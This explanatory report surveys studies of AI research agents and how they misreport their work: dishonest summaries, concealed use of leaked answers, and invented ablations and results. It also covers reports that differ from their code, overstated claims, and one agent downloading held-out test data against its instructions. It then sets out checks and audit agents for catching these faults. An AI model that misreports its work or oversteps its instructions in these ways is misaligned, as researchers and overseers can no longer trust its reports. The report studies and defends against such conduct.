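Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 but much better than the other Claude models in the test. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the system card, reports rates of 4.6% for the new release and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The 65% figure doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.6 misreports its ordinary work, because Anthropic chose transcripts in which an earlier model had misled the user, so every one contained a problem that a summary could hide. The transcripts were also shorter than those with similar failures in real use, and Sonnet 4.6 was summarising work it hadn't done. The comparison between models is more informative than either percentage, and it suggests a large improvement. Newer Claude models have come out since.

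Another test in the system card gave models the chance to see leaked answers. When asked about it afterwards, they nearly always admitted it. But if the instructions called using leaks "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention them in its final explanation. This suggests concealment, since simple forgetting shouldn't depend on what the act is called, but the label may also have led some models to ignore the leaked answers, leaving them with less to mention. Even when told to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the episodes in which it had found them.

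A report can also disclose a problem but understate it. In a data analysis test, Mythos 5 noticed that an existing script counted two people with no recorded age as being zero years old. The script gave a mean age of 35.24 for 42 people, but without the two false zeros the mean is 37.0. Mythos 5 left the script unchanged and explained that the zeros lowered the results, but called this way of handling missing ages a "convention". A researcher skimming its report could easily miss that 35.24 was wrong. Opus 4.8 fixed the error and told the user.

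### Papers that don't match their code

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, compared agents' research reports with the code behind them. They started with 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, and excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Of the remaining 96 repositories, 28 (29%) had at least one mismatch between report and code.

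The rate across all 188 repositories could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the excluded ones had a mismatch, to 64%, if all of them did.

These are the problems that the audit found, and some repositories had more than one:

| Problem | Count |
|---|---|
| The module runs, but its main steps differ substantially from the description | 10 |
| Test data or labels leak into training or tuning | 7 |
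| The code omits the claimed settings or fixes them at arbitrary values | 4 |
| A described method or module is absent | 4 |
| A module exists but the program bypasses it or never calls it | 1 |
| Somebody wrote the result into the code instead of computing it | 1 |
| The code uses invented data or a small subset in place of the claimed dataset | 0 |
| Other documentation and reproducibility problems | 6 |

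Absent modules, dummy modules and hard-coded results are the clearest cases of partial work reported as complete. There were six such cases, affecting at most 6% of the 96 repositories. More often, the agent finished something other than what it described.

For example, one report attributed a drop in error (from 0.1829 to 0.1539) to "propensity features", which are estimates of how likely each person was to receive a treatment. The evaluation code used a different technique, so a researcher who relied on this report would be building on a method that the experiment never tested.

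Shen and colleagues built ReAgent, an auditing program that uses GPT-5.4. ReAgent first compares the report with the code without running anything, then runs the experiments. Human auditors determined the right answers, and Claude models flagged possible problems for them to check.

The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33 repositories, but in eight of these the report did not match the code. A check that only reran the experiments would have passed all eight. ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code.

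Reproducing the number gave little assurance that the description was right. Mismatches appeared in 24% of the repositories whose numbers could be reproduced (8 of 33) and 32% of the others (20 of 63), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Reading the code also produced errors. The published accuracy and recall imply that it caught 23 of the 28 faulty repositories and raised false alarms on 16 of the 68 sound ones. OpenAI's Codex, using the same material and model, caught 19 and raised 47 false alarms.

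### Invented ablations in Jr. AI Scientist

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code. The system proposes a change, has Claude Sonnet 4 implement it in Claude Code, runs the experiments, and writes a new paper. It also runs ablations, which are tests that remove or vary one part of a method to see how much it matters.

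The team generated six papers from each of three starting papers and picked the best of each six. At least two of the three chosen papers described additional experiments that were never run, though the instructions forbade this. The third described a processing step that was optional in the code and that the experiments hadn't used.

Three papers are too few to estimate a rate, and they are unrepresentative because of how they were selected. In one case, the team passed over papers that an AI reviewer had scored higher, because those papers contained more false numbers and claims.

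The made-up results tended to be in the ablations and analysis, which readers are less likely to check than the main results. Feedback from an AI reviewer made the problem worse. When it criticized a draft for having too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score rose. The reviewer saw only the paper, so it couldn't tell that the experiments had never been run.

Miyai and colleagues told the agent "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS", but it still tended to invent results unless it also had a detailed, well-organised summary of the real ones. Missing information therefore seems to be part of the cause, at least when one agent runs the experiments and another writes them up. It can't be the whole cause, because an agent without a result could have reported that it was missing.

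The same system also made what looks like an honest mistake. Its task was to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and it improved the score by normalising the results within each batch. In that repository, each batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, so the batches leaked information about the answer. The agent had run the experiment and obtained the improved score, so checking that the experiment took place would not have shown that the improvement was invalid.

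### Eight claims reported, three met

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between what an agent plans and what it carries out. Nine research systems were given a project based on a published method for decoding movement from brain recordings. The researchers had set ten claims in advance that the project should establish, each with a success criterion. Averaged over two runs and two AI judges, the systems scored 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning and 42.2 for carrying out the experiments.

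During the first run, each system also logged the claims that it considered established. This table compares that number with the number that Claude Opus 5, one of the judges, considered met, out of ten:

| System | Reported | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 3 |
| ARIS (Codex with GPT-5.5 and added research skills) | 8 | 1 |
| Orchestra (Codex with GPT-5.5 and added research skills) | 8 | 1 |
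| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 2 | 3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1 |

The other two systems reported no successes and had none. At least 25 of the 37 reported successes fell short of the criterion, even assuming that the systems reported as many of the claims they met as possible. But Kimi Code and plain Codex with GPT-5.5 reported fewer successes than the judge found.

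GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how the gap arose. One claim was that the decoder still worked with only 20% of its recording units, but the system tested it with 70%. Another was about the decoder's speed on data from three subjects, but the system timed it on data shaped like one subject's. For the main claim, the system chose its own baselines instead of the required ones, and the decoder still lost to one of them on one subject. The system used only 1.7 of the 72 hours it had for the whole project, so it can't have cut the experiments for lack of time.

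However, some of these 25 may not be false reports. In the full runs, the systems wrote their own claims and never saw the official criteria, so a system could succeed at a narrower experiment and report that accurately. When Jiang and colleagues ran each stage separately and supplied the paper's claims, criteria and plan, the three systems they tested met seven or eight of the ten by the same judge's count, up from one, one and three before. Better plans probably account for some of the gain, but agents clearly do better when they are told what counts as finished.

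The counts of met claims are also unreliable. GPT-6 Astra, the other judge, found that neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol met any claims in the first run. In the second run, Opus 5 gave GPT-6 Astra full marks for completing all ten claims. Under the rubric, only claims that meet their criteria get full marks, but the published count of met claims for that run is three.

Agents seem to overstate their work more often than they invent results. The judges had rules for penalising fabricated experiments and found none in the 12 runs scored in the first round. Under the same rules, they did catch one paper whose only figure came from a different results file than its caption stated.

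### Honest papers about small experiments

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports more encouraging evidence about honesty from its 2026 case studies. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each of two research questions from unpublished papers. The team reviewed the agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented results in either final paper. The agents started with more exciting claims but dropped them when the experiments didn't support them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one of the projects in Codex, also reported a negative result.

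In five cases, a subagent (a helper assigned part of the work by the main agent) made up or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work and caught all five. Without that instruction, some of the false results might have reached the papers.

The original researchers reviewed both papers and still considered them clear rejections. In one project, the agent planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration with three methods, tried the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other, it tested six hand-designed statistics, found that none worked, and argued that no useful signal of that kind existed. The agent reported these tests accurately, but its conclusion was far too broad for them. Viet Nguyen, a researcher on the original project, called it "a huge leap".

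When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of running a better experiment. That is more honest than the invented ablations in Jr. AI Scientist, but it leaves the research just as incomplete. Three runs without misreporting are also weak evidence about how often agents misreport, because a system that misrepresented results in half of its papers would still produce three honest ones in a row one time in eight.

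## Which checks work when there is no reference solution?

A researcher who asks for a new experiment has no expert's result to compare it with. They can still check whether the code made the comparison they asked for, and most of these checks don't require knowing the result.

### An invented extension, from start to finish

Suppose a repository trains a small model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The paper reports 90.0% accuracy on 2,000 test reviews. A researcher suspects that the model relies partly on the names of admired actors and directors. They ask an agent to add a setting, mask_names, that replaces every person's name with "someone" in the training and test reviews, and then to retrain the model. The agent may edit the data loader and add a masking script, a configuration file and a run script, but nothing else. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

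Before the agent edits anything, the researcher **reproduces the baseline** by running the original code with five random seeds. The average is 88.9%, below the published 90.0%, which may come from a lucky run or an older software version. Comparing the masked result with 90.0% would wrongly attribute a 1.1-point drop to masking names.

Rerunning the original experiment exposes missing data, incompatible software and results that no longer hold. The rerun has to come before any edits, because afterwards the researcher can't tell whether a discrepancy comes from the old code or the new. It can't expose a flaw in the original experiment, such as test reviews that also appear in the training data, because it repeats the flaw.

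The researcher also saves the training loss at each step and the model's answer to every test review, for use in the next check.

**One check is to run the edited code with the new feature switched off.** The agent reports 87.5% accuracy with masking, apparently a drop of 2.5 points from the published result. The researcher runs the edited code with `mask_names` off and the first seed. This should repeat the first baseline run exactly, but accuracy is 88.1% instead of 89.0%. To save memory, the agent had halved the maximum review length in a configuration file that every experiment shares. The researcher restores the old value, and all 2,000 answers match those from the baseline run.

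Comparing two runs' answers on each review is better than comparing their accuracy, since both can get 1,780 reviews right but disagree about which ones. The saved losses help to find the cause of a disagreement. If the losses differ at the first step, the data or the network's starting values have probably changed.

Exact equality isn't always possible. Some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, so even unedited code may give different results from one run to the next. Running the original code twice with the same seed will show whether this happens. If it does, running a few training steps on a CPU gives a stricter test.

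This check would probably have exposed both unrequested edits in RExBench, the changed metadata field and the moved output file, if the researcher had rerun the affected condition and its evaluation. Some extensions cannot be turned off, but there is usually a substitute for this check. For WinoDict, the researcher could run the original invented words through the new code.

A feature that does nothing will pass this check perfectly. So will a mistake that takes effect only when the feature is on.

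**Switch it on and look at the data.** The researcher reads 50 test reviews and finds a person's name in 41 of them, so masking should change about 80% of the reviews. They then add a few lines to the program:

```python
assert len(masked) == len(original)      # no reviews lost
assert masked_labels == original_labels  # no labels changed
changed = sum(a != b for a, b in zip(original, masked))
print(f"{changed / len(original):.0%} of reviews changed")
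```

The program prints 52%. The researcher's estimate from 50 reviews has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The masking step is missing many reviews.

Looking at intermediate values exposes code that never runs and edits that have no effect. In RExBench, it would have exposed the parse trees that never changed and the complexity scores of zero. It is less likely to catch mistakes that leave the values plausible. If the program missed some actors but wrongly masked the same number of cities, the percentage would look fine, so the researcher should also read a couple of dozen masked reviews.

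**Failures should stop the program.** The name-recognition library raises an error on long texts, and the agent had written an except block that returned those reviews unmasked. The researcher deletes the block, and the program crashes on the first long review. The agent then splits long reviews into paragraphs before looking for names, and the share of changed reviews rises to 81%.

The researcher could have forbidden silent fallback values in the original request. A workable rule is that every failure must either stop the run or add to a count that the program prints at the end. Searching the patch for "except" finds many fallbacks, and DeltaML-Bench's scanner automates a similar search, but some defaults don't use an except block and others are inside libraries. The rule can waste computing time if one malformed example stops a long run near the end. Processing all the data before training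 starts avoids most of that waste.

**Listing the changed files shows whether the patch stays within the agreed scope.** A single command lists the files that differ from the original repository. Here, they include the evaluation script as well as the four permitted files. The agent had added a rule that skips any review in which masked names make up more than a fifth of the words. This removed 60 very short reviews, so the masked model's accuracy was computed on 1,940 reviews and the baseline's on 2,000. The earlier run with masking off couldn't reveal the problem because the rule never applies without masking.

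Listing the files the agent changed takes seconds, so the researcher could sensibly have done it as soon as the agent finished. The list would also have pointed to the shared configuration file. But it can't expose a bad edit in a file the agent was allowed to change. If the agent's new configuration trained the model for four passes through the data instead of three, only a line-by-line comparison with the old configuration would show the difference.

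**Repeat over seeds.** With the three mistakes corrected, the researcher trains the masked model with the same five seeds:

| Seed | Without masking | With masking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 87.9% | −1.1 |
| 2 | 88.6% | 87.8% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 89.3% | 88.0% | −1.3 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 87.9% | −0.8 |
| 5 | 88.9% | 87.4% | −1.5 |
| Average | 88.9% | 87.8% | −1.1 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.31 points. For five pairs, the 95% interval around the average drop is

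1.1 ± 2.78 × 0.31 / √5 ≈ 1.1 ± 0.4

The drop is real for these test reviews, but it is less than half of the 2.5 points that the agent's first result suggested.

Repeating an experiment with different seeds protects against a lucky or unlucky training run, but not against a mistake that affects every run, as most silent errors do. With the faulty except block still in place, running five seeds would have produced consistent but wrong results.

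More seeds don't make up for a small test set either. Suppose masking changes whether the model is right on 6% of the reviews. For one pair of runs, the choice of reviews gives a standard error of about √(0.06 / 2,000), or 0.55 points. A different set of 2,000 reviews might therefore show a drop near zero or near two points, and only more reviews would narrow that range.

The code now does what the researcher asked, but the researcher's explanation could still be wrong. "Someone is superb in someone's new film" is odd English, and the model may do worse on odd text whether or not it relies on names. A control experiment could replace the same number of other words with "someone". None of the six checks would have shown the need for this control, because they test only whether the code carries out the requested comparison.

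### What RExBench's recommendations rest on

Edwards and colleagues make several recommendations to people who build agents, and most of them remain untested on the benchmark.

The best-supported approach is to let agents work in steps, as OpenHands did and aider didn't. On the CheckEval task, for instance, GPT-5 inspected a file in one OpenHands turn and wrote its code in the next. But OpenHands also had a shell and tools for searching the repository, so we can't tell from its higher scores how much working in steps helped.

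They also recommend a scratchpad where the agent can run small pieces of code, which would catch errors such as wrong file paths. They couldn't measure the benefit because Python was switched off, but Kim and colleagues' debugging results suggest it could be large.

Edwards and colleagues also propose undoing a bad step by reverting its edits and calling the model again. They had in mind models such as DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes reasoned at length and then changed nothing. Current models may need less help with that problem, but being able to return to an earlier state is useful after any bad edit.

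For the longer term, they want stricter verification, preferably built into the agent so that users don't have to check everything by hand. They didn't build or test this. The only remedy they tested for over-editing was an instruction to leave everything else unchanged, which didn't prevent it. They call for a more targeted solution but don't specify one. The feature-off run and the list of changed files are reasonable candidates, since neither depends on the agent following an instruction.

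Their last recommendation, better handling of long contexts, rests on the uncertain link between larger edits and failure.

### Can another agent find the mistakes?

Checking every extension by hand takes time, so several groups have built agents that review other agents' work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves each request, report and version of the code. Separate audit agents can search these records, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun an analysis.

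To test the auditors, Queen and colleagues used records from a project on classifying stars whose brightness varies:

1. They took 50 claims from each of three systems: DiscoveryAgent, another research agent called Kosmos, and a coding agent running in a loop.
2. They altered 25 of each system's claims to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections of claims.
3. They gave an auditor the claims and the system's records, and asked it to identify the false ones.

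They scored the auditors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) with recall (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.6-Sol, as the auditor, scored an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records, about the same as an auditor that found 24 of the 25 false claims and raised one false alarm would score. When the auditor had only the report, F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

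The auditors with only a report had an F1 of 0.268, while flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667. They must have missed most of the 25 false claims. If every flag was correct, they found about four. A researcher who gives another model only an agent's summary and asks whether it looks right is therefore unlikely to learn much from the answer.

Audits sometimes missed problems even when the records were available. In the Kosmos case, a claim gave the share of the data that included a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Three of six audits noticed the change; the summary in the records gave no figure and only pointed to another file. In the coding agent's case, Queen and colleagues had removed a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.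 This miss is the most worrying for someone extending a repository, since reusing validation data this way can inflate the result without changing any number in the report.

The near-perfect score covers only one kind of error. The altered claims contradicted records that still held the correct values, so an auditor could find them by careful comparison. In the film-review example, the faulty except block would have produced a log, a results file and a summary that all agreed, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well errors in research records were detected, not scientific correctness. Naturally occurring mistakes seem to be harder to find. The ReAgent audit, which looked for mismatches produced by the agents themselves, had an F1 of only about 0.69.

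Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find errors planted in a paper about protein mutations. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the full records and an audit agent. The reviewers with the agent found 3.50 planted errors each on average, against 0.25 for the others. The direction of this result is convincing, but the abstract's figure of 14 times as many errors is not, because the four reviewers without the agent found only one planted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. It is also hard to separate the agent's contribution from that of the extra records.

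Reviewers with audit agents reported 33 findings, 14 of which matched a planted error. Some of the other 19 may have been real errors that nobody had planted, but the agents also raised false alarms. In one session, an agent withdrew its claim of a numerical error after a reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure.

The project also produced a mistake that nobody had planted. An audit agent traced some suspicious predictions to the round in which DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the held-out test data, against its instructions. The team returned to the checkpoint from the end of the fifth round, blocked the relevant web addresses and continued. In this one case, saved checkpoints may have spared the team from starting again, a benefit that an F1 score can't measure.

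### Blind spots that models share

An obvious objection to automated review is that the reviewer may make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the code. The chance that a mistake survives is

P(mistake) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the agent made it)

Suppose 30% of a coding agent's extensions contain a silent error and a reviewer model overlooks 20% of errors in general. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 6% of extensions will contain an undetected error. If the reviewer overlooks half of the agent's errors, 15% will.

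Using a reviewer from a different company may not solve the problem. On RExBench's Mission Impossible task, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 made the same mistake. The DiscoveryAgent experiment can't show how common shared mistakes are, because the researchers deliberately altered the claims instead of collecting an agent's own misunderstandings.

It is better to give the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Two models may both think an edit is harmless, but if the edited code gives different results from the original with the new feature switched off, the edit has changed existing behaviour. The reviewing agent can run these checks and investigate any failures, leaving the researcher to judge whether the experiment makes sense.

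### Agreeing on the experiment before it runs

A reviewer also needs to know what the researcher asked for. If the researcher asked for five seeds and the agent runs three and reports all three, the reviewer can't tell from the results alone that two are missing.

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a study contract, which a person approves before the run and the agent can't change afterwards. They write it as

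*C* = (*Q*, *D*, *A*, *M*, *R*, *O*, *H*, *Π*)

For the film-review experiment, the parts could be:

- *Q*, the question and the widest claim allowed: whether masking names lowers this model's accuracy on these reviews.
- *D*, the exact version of the data.
- *A*, the conditions to compare: masked and unmasked.
- *M*, the metrics and decision rules: average accuracy over five seeds, with a 95% interval for the difference.
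- *R*, the expected runs: two conditions with five seeds each, ten in all.
- *O*, the required evidence: a log, a results file and the share of changed reviews for every run.
- *H*, the record of who approved the plan.
- *Π*, the changes that the agent may make without asking, such as restarting a crashed run.

Software stores a digital fingerprint of the approved plan, so any later edit to the plan invalidates the approval. The list of expected runs prevents failed runs from being left out of the record. In Waks and Glocker's example, 20 of the 24 planned runs succeed, but the record must account for all 24. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run.

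The contract also has to specify which settings are part of the experiment's scientific design. Batch size can affect how a network trains, even though it may look like an engineering detail, so Waks and Glocker would have each contract say whether the agent may change it.

Their main argument is logical rather than empirical. Two studies could produce identical files, both missing a particular results table, when the first study's contract requires the table and the second's makes it optional. The first study is then incomplete and the second is complete, but no reviewer who sees only the files, however capable, can tell them apart.

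They also ran a small test with eight pairs of study packages, each pair containing a sound version and one with a planted fault. Eighteen language models judged every package without seeing the approved plan. Of the 144 faulty cases, the models flagged 104, declined to judge 32, and gave no usable answer in the other eight, so they never called a faulty package sound.

The models flagged contradictions far more often than omissions. Six of the faults left a visible contradiction, such as one method getting a larger budget than another, and the models flagged 101 of those 108 cases. The other two faults were a missing description of how the data were split, which two of the 18 models flagged, and a missing results file, which one model flagged.

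A simple program caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence that programs are better reviewers than models. The program had the approved plan and a rule written for the specific fault in each package. The models had neither, and they were prompted not to treat missing evidence as a defect. Waks and Glocker acknowledge this and say a fair test would give both the same information.

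Waks and Glocker address the objection that a fixed plan prevents the agent from responding to what it finds. They argue that the contract should fix the rules for adapting and leave the exact course of the work open. An agent that wants to go further can request an amendment or label the extra work as exploratory. This seems right in principle, but so far only a limited version works in their software, covering retries and which attempts may start.

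An agent rewarded for meeting its contracts might also propose trivial studies that are easy to complete. In the extensions this report covers, the researcher chooses the experiment, which removes most of that risk. A more basic limitation is that a contract can enforce a badly designed experiment as strictly as a good one. If the film-review contract left out the control that uses other words, the agent could satisfy every clause without answering the question.

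Waks and Glocker state that nobody has yet measured whether their contracts lead to better research. A researcher can still try the idea without their software by writing half a page that lists the permitted files, the comparison, the seeds and the required output. Any reviewer, human or model, could then check the agent's work against that page.

### The cost in computing and human time

Five seeds for each of two conditions means ten full runs. Judging by RExBench's reference runs, that would take about five GPU hours for WinoDict and 60 for Reasoning or Reciting. These runs can wait until quicker checks pass. Inspecting the patch and the masked text needs no training, and a hundred-step run with the feature off will expose many unintended changes.

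Automated review may also become cheaper if agents keep organised records. Queen and colleagues tried two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, which did almost as well as Sol on DiscoveryAgent's records but fell further behind it on the other systems' records.

Human time is harder to save, even at a company that builds these models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research and development but people remain involved. According to Decrypt's October 2026 coverage of the report, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure measures involvement in writing code, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining changes a person reviewed afterwards. This may be changing. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its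 successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).
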